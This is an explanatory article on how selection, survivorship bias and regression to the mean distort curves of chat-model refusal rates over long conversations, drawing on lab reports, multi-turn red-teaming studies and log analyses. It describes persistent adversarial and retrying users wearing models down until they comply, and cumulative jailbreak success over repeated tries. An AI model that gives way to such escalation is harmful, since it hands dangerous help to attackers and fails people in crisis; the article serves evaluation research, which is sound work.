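# Selection and survivorship bias in measuring how a language model's safety changes over a conversation

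## What it means to say that a model gets less safe as a conversation goes on

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their chat models to decline dangerous requests and to respond with care to people in distress. Developers and researchers have reported that this training works less reliably late in a long conversation than at its start. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. It gave the example of a model that correctly points someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period gives an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

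Evidence that a model gets less safe as a conversation goes on is usually a curve that plots the share of refusals or safe replies against the turn of the conversation. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The curve can fall even if the model behaves the same late in a conversation as it does early. Users quit some conversations and continue others, and testers drop some requests and keep others, so the conversations observed at turn 30 may differ from those that began. Selection is any process that causes such a difference. Survivorship bias is the error of treating the conversations that lasted as representative of all that started.

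Later statements by the laboratories mostly compare one model with another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in longer conversations, on new test cases that the company chose because they were likely to produce failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it does not give the rates before and after. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the risk emerges from the broader context and is not explicit in any single request. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more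 often than recent Claude models.

Comparing a single-turn score with a multi-turn score does not measure a decline either. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of multi-turn scenarios on the same subject. The multi-turn test also measures whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so the 12.6-point difference combines any effect of the conversation with the effect of a different and probably harder marking scheme.

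### How a chat model produces a late reply

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model can therefore refuse on one run and comply on the next in the same conversation, so a single reply is one sample of its behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes in a footnote that this also applies to models that work unattended for hours, where replaying an earlier incident may not reproduce the same action, partly because of randomness.

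The model stores nothing between turns. Each time the user writes, the chat program resends the whole conversation, usually preceded by the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the model computes its reply from that text. If the conversation outgrows the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, the program has to cut or summarize the older part. The model's parameters are the same at turn 40 as at turn 1, and only the text before the question differs. "Degrade", in OpenAI's sentence, can therefore only describe how the same model responds to a longer and different input.

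This lets experimenters write the earlier part of a conversation themselves, which researchers studying human conversation cannot do. Anthropic took real conversations in which users of older Claude models had expressed mental health struggles, and had newer models continue them midway. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. According to Anthropic, the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Such a test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start it did not produce, but not how often its own conversations would have reached that point.

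To draw a curve, a researcher also needs to label each reply. Refusing a request overlaps only partly with being safe. Refusing a harmless question is a fault, a person in crisis needs support more than a refusal, and OpenAI trains GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where details could be dangerous. Because there can be thousands of replies, most studies use an automated judge, a second model that reads each reply and assigns it a category. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes graders of this kind that check whether a reply broke the relevant policy.

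Judges agree much more on some categories than on others. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, two judges gave the same refusal label to 97.9% of 2,376 replies from Google's Gemini. For the same model's replies, the rate of unsafe compliance was 6.4% with one judge and 17.4% with the other. Refusal is therefore easier to measure consistently, but it is a narrower outcome. Human experts don't provide a reliable standard either, since the clinicians who scored mental health replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

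### Five explanations of a falling curve

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, report one of the steepest declines. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a user who never gives up, and a fixed classifier labeled every reply. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at the model's 51st reply (depth 101 in the paper, which counts messages from both sides). Every conversation continued to its planned depth, even after an unsafe reply, so early endings can't explain the decline, but several other causes remain possible.

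One possible cause is a history effect, in which earlier turns of the conversation change the model's behavior. A model that has conceded a little may concede more. If this is the cause, the decline should depend on the content of the earlier turns and should disappear when an experimenter replaces them with neutral text of the same length. Salmani and Lewis favor this explanation. After about depth 30 to 40, a classifier rated roughly half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse, so the harmfulness of the latest message cannot be all that matters. They caution that the user can pursue the harmful aim indirectly through messages that pass the classifier. Earlier turns can also make a model safer. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to treat an ordinary-looking request more carefully when earlier messages showed distress or harmful intent.

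A length effect comes from the amount of text before a request, or from the request's position in that text, whatever the text says. If a length effect explains a fall in refusals, filler (uninformative text of a chosen length) should lower refusals as much as real conversation does, and the fall should follow the number of tokens more closely than the number of turns. OpenAI found its models "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long unattended runs. That fits a length effect, but those runs also filled up with the model's own earlier work, so history could have contributed. Salmani and Lewis's result is ambiguous for the same reason, since the amount of text grew as fast as the number of concessions.

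Selection of conversations can make a model look less safe over time even if the model does not change. If conversations with many refusals end early, the average refusal rate falls at later turns because the mix of conversations changes. In that case, full records should show that the conversations that run long already had fewer refusals at turn 1. The fall should also vanish in a fixed panel, a set of conversations that all run to the same turn and that the researcher scores at every turn. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of users who announce that they intend to treat themselves, counted all 4,000 conversations at each of three turns and still found that unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0%, then fell to 53.1%. Conversations ending early cannot explain those changes. "Less safe the longer it goes on" does not describe them well either, since the third turn was safer than the second.

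Testers can also create an apparent decline in safety through their choice of which requests to keep or which tries to count. If they keep only requests that the model refused at first, the refusal rate starts at 100%, and chance alone will lower it, because some of those first refusals were due to chance. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, reports a figure based on this kind of selection. Among conversations that began with a refusal, 8% later ended in an unsafe action for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. This figure is useful for measuring how well a refusal lasts, but it would be misleading as the second point of a curve.

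A longer conversation gives an attacker more tries, which raises the total chance of an unsafe reply even if each reply carries the same risk as the first. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, and the unsafe rate for one type of risk rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The simulated attacker's extra tries could explain this rise. Researchers can test this explanation by making the same number of tries in separate conversations. If those tries succeed as often, the length of the conversation had no effect of its own.

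Finally, the requests or the grading may change. Users may start with mild requests and move to more serious ones, or the reverse, and the curve then reflects the change in requests. If that fully explains the slope, putting the same request at every turn flattens the curve. A stricter judge shifts the whole curve up or down but leaves its slope roughly unchanged. A judge affects the slope only if it makes different errors at late turns than at early ones. This could happen when the judge receives the entire transcript, since safety classifiers can also fail on long inputs, the subject of *LongGuard* (2026). Grading also changes between publications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores outside its table are generally not comparable with those in it.

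### What the usual plot shows, and what it leaves out

A little notation makes the selection problem exact. Take requests that the model ought to refuse. Let Y_t equal 1 if the model refuses at turn t and 0 if it does not, and let S_t equal 1 if the conversation is still going at turn t and 0 if it has ended. E[...] stands for an average. The usual plot shows E[Y_t | S_t = 1], the refusal rate among conversations that are still going. The question people bring to the plot is often about E[Y_t], the refusal rate at turn t had every conversation continued. The gap between them is

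E[Y_t | S_t = 1] − E[Y_t] = P(S_t = 0) × (E[Y_t | S_t = 1] − E[Y_t | S_t = 0]).

The first factor on the right is the share of conversations that have ended by turn t. The second is the refusal rate in the surviving conversations minus the rate the ended ones would have shown at turn t. No log contains the ended conversations' rate, because the model never wrote those replies. At turn 1 no conversation has ended, so the gap is zero. Later it stays at zero only if the ended conversations would have had the same refusal rate as the surviving ones.

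This condition tends to fail when users' decisions to leave depend on earlier replies, because those replies help predict later ones. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 conversations, the wording of half leads the model to refuse 90% of the time at every turn, and the wording of the other half leads it to refuse 30% of the time at every turn. Half of the users who meet a refusal leave at once, and nobody else leaves.

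| Turn | Still going, 90% group | Still going, 30% group | Refusal rate among those still going | Refusal rate had all continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 550 | 850 | 54% | 60% |
| 3 | 303 | 723 | 48% | 60% |
| 5 | 92 | 522 | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | 5 | 232 | 31% | 60% |

The plotted refusal rate halves in ten turns, even though the model's tendency to refuse doesn't change in any conversation. The drop depends on both the departures and the differences between conversations in how likely the model is to refuse. If the model had a 60% chance of refusing in every conversation, independently at each turn, the same departures would have left the curve flat, because a refusal at turn 1 would not help predict whether the model refuses at turn 2.

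Selection can hide a real decline as well as produce a false one. If the stopping rule, the condition under which a conversation ends, instead ended each of these conversations at the first reply that is not a refusal, the remaining conversations would come mostly from the 90% group. The plotted refusal rate would then rise from 60% to 75% at turn 2 and 84% at turn 3. Real studies use rules of this kind. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) had a scripted user with suicidal thoughts turn down the suggestion to seek help up to ten times, and ended the conversation at the first reply without a referral. Of 2,550 conversations, 1,852 ended that way and 698 ran to the limit. The rule does not distort the study's reported count of how many times a chatbot persisted, but a plot of referral rates among the conversations still running would make the chatbots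 look better than they are.

"Had every conversation continued" also requires an assumption about what the departed users would have said next. E[Y_t] can depend on whether they would have repeated the same request or made a new one. A laboratory test specifies the user's messages in a script, so its result holds only for that script.

### Three questions that one curve cannot answer together

E[Y_t | S_t = 1] is the right quantity for measuring what users who stay in a conversation encounter. Users' decisions to stay or leave do not bias it, because the question is only about those who stay. Conversations sampled from real use are the best data for estimating it. OpenAI estimates such rates before a release by taking recorded ChatGPT conversations, having the new model rewrite the last reply and labeling the result automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast about 8.6 breaches of its harassment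 policy per 100,000 turns. The earlier replies in those conversations came from GPT-5.5, so the forecast assumes that the conversations would have gone much the same way with the new model. Test sets built from hard cases measure something different, and OpenAI says that error rates on its own such sets do not represent average traffic. Estimates from recorded conversations are biased if those conversations differ from the ones that go unrecorded, for instance if users who withhold their data talk about different things.

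Measuring what length does to a given conversation means comparing E[Y_t] at a late turn with E[Y_1], for the same conversations and comparable requests. This is the change that the word "degrade" refers to, and selection can bias its measurement in either direction, as the invented example showed. A fixed panel removes the part due to early endings. The remaining change still combines the history effect with the length effect in the narrow sense. A developer would want to know which is responsible, since better handling of long inputs would do little for a model that becomes less safe by staying consistent with its own earlier concessions.

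Cumulative failure, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply up to a given turn, measures what a persistent adversary can obtain. In *TAF-MED* it reached 71.6%, above the rate at any single turn. The measure should reflect both extra tries and the attacker's skill at changing course, because a real attacker will use them. OpenAI tests its models against attack strategies that "probe, adapt, and escalate" within a conversation. Ending a test at the first success doesn't change the figure, because that conversation already counts as a failure. But if a tester abandons a conversation at turn 4 and counts it as safe through turn 20, the adversary looks weaker than it is. Dropping the requests that succeeded immediately has the same effect. Cumulative failure can be high even if the model's thirtieth reply is as safe as its first.

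## Find out which conversations continue, and why

A chat log records where a conversation stopped but usually not why. The reason determines whether the remaining conversations have a higher or lower refusal rate than the full set. For requests that the model should refuse, the table below compares the plotted refusal rate at later turns with the rate if every conversation had continued. A plotted rate that is too low can make safety appear to decline when it hasn't, and one that is too high can hide a real decline.

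| How the conversation ends | What remains at later turns | Plotted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A satisfied user leaves after an answer | More conversations in which the model tends to refuse | Too high |
| A user gives up after a refusal | More conversations in which the model tends to answer | Too low |
| A tester stops at the first unsafe answer | More conversations in which the model tends to refuse | Too high |
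| The turn budget runs out | The same mix up to the limit, and nothing after it | Unbiased up to the limit, then missing |
| The context window fills up | More conversations with short replies, such as refusals | Usually too high |
| The product closes the chat | Fewer hostile or dangerous conversations | Too low if the model was refusing in them, too high if it had begun to comply |

### What the records show about endings

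*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages gave positive feedback in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models. The same breakdown implies that about 43% of follow-up messages were new attempts at a request the user had already made. Many people therefore continue because an earlier reply fell short, and some of those who got what they wanted leave without saying so.

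Satisfied and frustrated users can leave identical records. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined nearly 88,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and found that 27.7% consisted of one question and one reply. The paper treats these as immediate successes. A user who closed the window after a refusal would have left the same record, although people may be less inclined to share such a conversation.

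Labeling what users write only partly helps to explain why they leave. The labels in *WildFeedback* (2024) include "positive closure", for users who end the conversation positively without asking for more. When GPT-4 applied the labels, it found about 73% of the signs of satisfaction that human experts had marked, but only 48% of the signs of dissatisfaction. A researcher who relied on GPT-4's labels to infer why people left would miss a larger share of the frustrated users than of the satisfied ones.

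*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and a user's attachment to the chatbot could explain both the messages and the length. Whatever the cause, such conversations make up a larger share of later turns, so the rate of these messages can rise with the turn number even if the chatbot is no more likely to write them late in any given conversation.

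A technical fault can end a conversation even when testers set the stopping rule themselves. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 1,852 conversations ended because a reply didn't refer the user to help. In 21 of them, that reply had no visible text, and 12 of those 21 came from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Excluding these conversations raised that model's average persistence from 9.33 to 9.75 out of the scripted user's ten refusals of help. The correction is small, but it falls mostly on one model, so it affects comparisons between models.

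A turn limit removes evidence about later turns without changing the mix of conversations before the limit. In early 2023 Microsoft limited its new chatbot to five turns per session because, according to Bing's announcement, very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". About 1% of conversations had at least 50 messages, or 25 turns. After the change, researchers could not use new logs to check whether the model got worse at turn 20. At the limit, the product asked users to start a new topic with an empty context, so an exchange that needed twelve turns would be logged as three conversations.

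Long answers use up a token limit, such as the context window, in fewer turns than short refusals do. If the program ends the chat when the window is full, conversations with many refusals will tend to reach the most turns.

Companies have also begun to let models end conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature that Claude may use as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. The feature therefore removes conversations with many refusals, which lowers the refusal rate among those that continue. Anthropic directs Claude not to use it when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so records of crisis conversations should be less affected by this selection. According to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026), Anthropic extended the practice with an October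 2026 rule against repeated, needless abuse of its models, which it enforces mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

OpenAI's version depends on what the user appears to be doing, regardless of whether the model has refused earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Ending these chats will lower the refusal rate at later turns if the model had been refusing in them, and raise it if the model had begun to comply. ChatGPT logs from before and after this change will contain different kinds of conversation at late turns, even if the model is the same.

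### One unchanging model, two opposite curves

Users can leave after an answer as well as after a refusal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, the model has an 80% chance of refusing at each turn in half of the conversations and a 20% chance in the other half. 50% of users leave after a refusal, and 10% leave after an answer. Testers then run the same 1,000 conversations, but they continue after every refusal and stop at the first answer.

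| Turn | Users leave: conversations still going (80% group / 20% group) | Users leave: plotted refusal rate | Testers stop: conversations still going (80% group / 20% group) | Testers stop: plotted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 / 500 | 50% | 500 / 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 290 / 410 | 45% | 400 / 100 | 68% |
| 3 | 168 / 336 | 40% | 320 / 20 | 76% |
| 5 | 57 / 226 | 32% | 205 / 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 / 84 | 23% | 67 / 0 | 80% |

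If every conversation had continued, the refusal rate would have been 50% throughout. The users' departures make the measured rate fall by more than half, while the testers' rule makes it rise to 80%.

One expression covers both cases. Let r be the share of users who leave after a refusal, a the share who leave after an answer, and p the chance that the model refuses. From each turn to the next, a group of conversations keeps the fraction

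(1 − a) − p × (r − a).

If 50% of users leave after a refusal (r = 0.5) and 10% leave after an answer (a = 0.1), the group with 80% refusals keeps 58% of its conversations per turn and the other group keeps 82%. The ratio of the first group to the second shrinks by a factor of 0.71 every turn, and the plotted refusal rate drifts toward 20%. Under the testers' rule, r = 0 and a = 1, so each group keeps a fraction equal to its refusal rate p, and the ratio grows fourfold every turn. If users leave equally often after refusals and answers, the curve stays flat however many people leave. If 50% leave after an answer and 10% after a refusal, the curve rises to 55% at turn 2 and 77% at turn 10.

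Plotting only the 88 or so conversations that reached turn 10 replaces the false decline with a false rise. In those conversations, the refusal rate is about 15% at each of the first nine turns and 23% at the tenth. Users stay more often after answers than after refusals, so conversations that reach turn 10 tend to have few refusals in their first nine turns. The tenth reply isn't filtered this way, because a conversation is included whether or not the user stays after it.

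### Measuring whether refusals drive users away

The example assumes that refusals make people leave. Kireyev (2026) tested this in *RAW* on records of real use. Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer would not show whether refusals cause this, because the two groups asked for different things, and people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies. A company could instead refuse requests at random, but it would then have to answer risky requests that its model would normally refuse. Platforms that rent a model from another company can't adjust its refusals.

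Kireyev instead used the randomness in how models write, which leads the same model to refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo contain the same request, word for word, for an invented episode of a cartoon series. The model refused nine times and answered once. Which of the ten users got the answer was largely random, much as it would be in a randomized experiment.

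The data covered 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, drawn from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. The analysis used only conversations whose opening message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation classifier, a low threshold that mainly excludes requests with no sign of risk. The outcome was whether the user sent a second message, which opens turn 2. Kireyev calls this the third message because the count includes the model's reply.

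The simplest version of the method is matching, which pairs a refused conversation with an answered one whose opening message is nearly identical and has nearly the same moderation score. To find similar messages, a program turns each opening message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Kireyev then compares how often users continued after a refusal and after an answer. Matching is easy to understand but discards most of the data. For the open-weight model Vicuna-13b, 537 refusals yielded only 61 pairs.

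The main estimates come from a doubly robust estimator, which uses all the conversations. It needs two predictions for each one, both based on the opening message and its moderation score. Call m the chance that the user continues if the model answers, and e the chance that the model refuses. Let C equal 1 if the user in fact continued and 0 if not, and let N be the number of refused conversations. The estimated effect of a refusal is then

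(1/N) × [sum over refused conversations of (C − m) − sum over answered conversations of w × (C − m)], where w = e / (1 − e).

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they were predicted to do after an answer. The second corrects that prediction by checking it against users who did get an answer, and the weight w gives the most influence to those whose requests the model was likely to refuse. In one of the refused cartoon conversations, the user had a predicted 29% chance of continuing after an answer but left, which counts 0.29 toward a loss. The user who got the answer also left, despite a predicted chance of 37%. This suggests that the predictions for such requests are too high, so the correction adds back 0.37. In large samples the estimator gives the right result if either the predictions of continuing or the predictions of refusal are accurate. Kireyev made the predictions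 for each conversation with models fitted to other conversations, so that no conversation influenced its own prediction.

Some models appeared in two pools of users, so there were 19 combinations of model and pool. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The reduction was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 (17.4 points) and smaller for the versions of November 2023 (13.4) and January 2024 (9.8). The other six combinations showed no clear effect. One of them involved the original Llama-13b, the only model in the study not trained as a chat assistant.

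A small loss in percentage points can be a large proportional loss. Kireyev's figures imply that about 7% of users continued after GPT-4o refused their risky requests, whereas about 10% would have continued if it had answered. This 3-point loss, the smallest in the range, is more than a quarter of the users who would have stayed.

For Koala-13b, an open-weight chat model from 2023, the raw comparison overstated the effect of refusal on continuation several-fold. Refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. After adjustment, the gap was 3 points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point decrease to a 0.2-point increase. The published figures imply that roughly 8% of refused users continued, compared with 29% of those who got an answer. About 11% of the refused users would have continued if the model had answered them. Most of the raw gap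 therefore came from differences in the users and their requests.

### How far a hidden cause could change the result

These estimates all assume that the embedding and the moderation score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to stay. Those two measures might miss a writing style, or a sign of an attempted attack, that the model reacts to. Kireyev used a method from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be for a result to lose statistical significance. The method expresses that strength as a number called gamma. A gamma of 3 means the factor would have to triple the odds of refusal for one member of a matched pair relative to the other. Six of the 13 combinations had a gamma above 3, and the original GPT-4 reached 6.3.

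That count slightly overstates the evidence. Two of the six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini with ordinary users, showed no clear effect in the main analysis. Their high gammas come from cruder matching on the moderation score alone, which paired, for instance, a request for a program to destroy the world with an exam question about facial nerves. A high gamma here means that the raw gap is large, but the difference in content may have produced that gap. The results for the original GPT-4 and the November 2023 version are more convincing because their gammas come from pairs with similar content.

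Errors in labeling refusals are another possible weakness. The two automated judges in the study agreed on 89% of first replies. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with the second judge alone, the three GPT-4 versions still lost 7 to 14 points, but the loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 points to 1.8, too little to distinguish from zero.

The method also works worst for the models that refuse most predictably. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, and its predicted chance of refusing was above 90% for nearly half of those requests. That left few similar requests that it happened to answer, and Kireyev excluded the model from the main results. Selection can be strongest for such models, because consistently refusing certain requests makes a model's refusal rate vary widely between conversations.

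### Users who come back to try again

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception. Its users were 8 points more likely to continue after a refusal, by the adjusted estimate, but the confidence interval was wide (−6 to +22 points). Kireyev used a language model to classify these users' next messages. Of the messages that contained text, 78% retried the refused request or escalated it. Another 41% of all follow-ups were empty messages, which make the model produce another reply. In a spot check, the new reply frequently contained what the model had just refused to write.

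These were often the same people submitting the same text repeatedly. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the 8-point gain shrank to 2, with an interval that included zero. The pattern therefore seems to come from a group of persistent users rather than anything special about GPT-3.5 Turbo. Continuing after a refusal is a poor sign of satisfaction, because many users are retrying. Across all 13 combinations, 58% of non-empty follow-ups to a refusal rephrased or repeated the request, and 20% escalated with the kind of tactics attackers use, compared with 6.5% after an answer.

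Persistent users can make the measured refusal rate rise or fall over a conversation. If they leave once they have what they wanted, like testers who stop at the first answer, the refusal rate among the remaining conversations rises. If they stay and ask for more, their conversations show refusals followed by compliance. A researcher could conclude that the model became less safe as the conversation went on, when the user had only kept asking, with the same chance of refusal each time, until the model answered.

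Users who are refused also affect the first-turn data, because many retry in a new conversation. In the largest sample, from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 93% of conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once. Each time someone pastes a refused request into a new chat, the log gains another first turn that is likely to end in refusal. This raises the first-turn refusal rate and makes any later decline look steeper.

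### Reading a trend in a public chat log

Kireyev's estimates apply only to the first reply. They show whether a refusal changes the chance of one more message, not how it changes the total length of a conversation. Conversations diverge after the first reply, so two users who began with the same request may no longer be in comparable situations at turn 5. The two-group example keeps the departure rates constant at 50% and 10% over ten turns for convenience, and no measurement in the study supports that assumption. Real departure rates probably change, if only because impatient users leave first.

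The users were also unusual, because both collections come from free research platforms that attract enthusiasts and people testing models. Even on one platform, the effect of a refusal varied with the audience. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal with ordinary users and 2.9 in a sample of only risky requests. The newest model in the study is GPT-4.1 mini, and the logs end in July 2025. A company that wants to know how refusals affect its own users would have to repeat the analysis on its own logs, which Kireyev recommends doing about every quarter.

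For someone reading a trend, the raw gap matters more than the adjusted one, because the mix of conversations at turn 2 depends on which users left, whatever made them leave. The adjusted gap is useful for estimating how many users a company would keep if its model refused less. Koala-13b refused 37% of the risky opening requests, but by the figures above, only about 13% of the conversations that continued had begun with a refusal. If the model treated each user's second request exactly as it had treated the first, the plotted refusal rate would drop from 37% to 13% in a single turn, even though the model had not changed. Refusals that drove users away would account for little of that drop.

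Real second requests differ from first ones, so 13% is an extreme case and not an estimate of the bias in any published curve. The bias can also run in the other direction. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, conversations were more likely to continue after a refusal, by a raw gap of 13 points, which would raise the refusal rate at turn 2. The refusal rate could therefore fall in one public log and rise in another even if the two models behave identically over time.

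Before interpreting such a curve, a reader should check how many conversations are still going at each turn, and how often they end after a refusal compared with after an answer. If those two rates are similar at every turn, this source of selection is weak. Platform rules can also end conversations. Every WildChat conversation with OpenAI's o1-mini stops after the first reply, which is too uniform to reflect users' choices, and Kireyev had to leave that model out. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or timestamps, so nobody can tell whether someone who left a conversation soon started another. Weighting the remaining conversations to stand in for the lost ones requires estimating who leaves at every turn, and Kireyev does this only for the first.

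## Choose the test requests and count failures so that no decline is built in

Even in a laboratory test, where no user leaves after a refusal, the tester's choice of requests or way of counting failures can make an unchanging model appear to get less safe.

### Keeping only the requests that the model refused

A request that the model answers at once can't show a refusal wearing off, so testers have a reason to drop it. *BLINDSPOT* drops such requests from its figure on refusals that later gave way. So does a study of many-shot prompts, which place many examples before the request.

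Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. The model refuses half of them 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The tester asks each request once and keeps those that the model refused, which on average are 45 from the first half and 25 from the second. The refusal rate for these 70 requests therefore starts at 100%. The tester then asks the same 70 again, each in a new chat. The model refuses about 53 of them (40.5 plus 12.5), or 76%. The rate has dropped by 24 points without any preceding conversation. Most of the drop comes from the 25 requests in the second half, which the model refused the first time by chance and refuses only about half the time when asked again.

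Statisticians call this regression to the mean. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), it can make natural variation in repeated data look like real change, and it becomes more noticeable when researchers follow up only a group they selected using a first measurement. *The mean side of the force* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that admits only patients whose diastolic blood pressure is at least 95. Some of those patients had an unusually high reading that day, so the group's average will fall on the next reading even if the drug does nothing. *Regressive research* discusses psychology experiments that select people for a low score on a test of awareness, and calls the effect a statistical inevitability whenever the score contains measurement error.

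The size of the built-in fall follows from how much the model wavers. Let q be the chance that the model refuses a particular request, and let E[...] be the average over all the requests the tester started with. Among the requests that pass the filter, the refusal rate on a fresh second try is E[q²] / E[q], so the fall from 100% is

E[q(1 − q)] / E[q].

In the example, the fall is 0.17 / 0.70, or 24 points. If the model always refused 70 requests and always answered the other 30, q(1 − q) would be zero for every request and the filter would cause no fall. If the model refused each request 70% of the time, the fall would be 30 points.

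The refusal rate falls only between the first and second tries. A third or tenth fresh try would again give 76%, so this filter can't explain a curve that keeps dropping after its second point. The opposite filter produces a false improvement. If the tester kept only the 30 requests the model answered, the refusal rate would rise from 0% to 57% on the next try.

### How much models waver on real test sets

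The built-in decline depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature 0 the most probable token is always chosen, while at temperature 1 tokens are drawn according to the model's probabilities. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across all 20 replies, compared with 13–24% across the five replies at temperature 1 and 5–12% across the five at temperature 0. The variation at temperature 0 came from small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and from inconsistency in the labeling model.

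Most requests therefore got the same label every time, so the filter would bias this test set less than the invented one. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, an average of 92.6% of a request's five replies shared the most common label, and the model refused about 79% of the time overall. Given these figures, keeping only refused requests would build in a fall of at most about 9 points. At temperature 0, the limit is about 2 points.

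The wavering is concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test set of borderline requests can therefore show a much larger false decline than a set of blatant ones, even on the same model.

### Selecting on one reply and measuring on another

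Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends taking two baseline measurements, one to select the subjects and the other to analyze. For a chat model, the tester sends every request twice, in separate new chats, and uses the first reply only to decide whether to keep the request and the second to measure the baseline. In the example, the baseline becomes 76%, and a model unaffected by the conversation will stay at 76% at every later turn.

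A stricter filter is a poor substitute. If the tester kept only requests that the model refused five times out of five, the refusal rate would still fall 12 points on the sixth try, from 100% to 88%. Only about 31 requests would remain, less than a third of the original set.

At temperature 0, a second reply to the same text is almost a copy of the first measurement. When *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its runs at that setting, only 12–58% of the replies were identical, but the verdict changed in just 1.0–4.3% of cases. A baseline refusal rate measured from second replies will therefore be near 100% even for requests that the model only just refuses. Every later turn changes the text, and even a trivial change may lead the model to answer some of those requests. Scientifically Sound advises taking the second measurement on a different occasion because it will be less correlated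 with the first. The closest equivalent here is to reword the request slightly without changing its meaning or harmfulness.

The tester can also avoid the problem by keeping all 100 requests. The refusal rate then starts at 70%, and any later change is a change in how the model replies to the same requests.

### Why cumulative failure keeps rising

Cumulative failure can never go down, because a later safe reply does not undo an earlier failure. If each of k tries at a request is independent and has the same chance p of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one is

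1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, it is 1% after one try and about 60% after 90.

This formula gives too high a figure if p is the average for a test set whose requests have different values of p. The table uses the 100 requests above. The model answers half of them 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so the average is 30%.

| Fresh tries per request | Unsafe replies on each try | At least one unsafe reply, if p were 30% for every request | At least one unsafe reply, with the two groups |
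|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 57% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 69% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 83% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% | 94% |

The two-group figure is lower because extra tries on requests that have already failed don't raise the figure. After a few tries nearly all the easy requests have failed, so any further rise has to come from requests the model usually refuses. The correct calculation applies the formula to each request separately and then averages the results.

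In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined this with data from repeated attacks on several models over 159 harmful requests. For each request, the success rate approached 100% exponentially fast, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests approached it much more slowly for most models, because a few requests had an extremely low chance of success per try. The average rose faster for Llama 3 8B, against which every request succeeded within the number of tries allowed.

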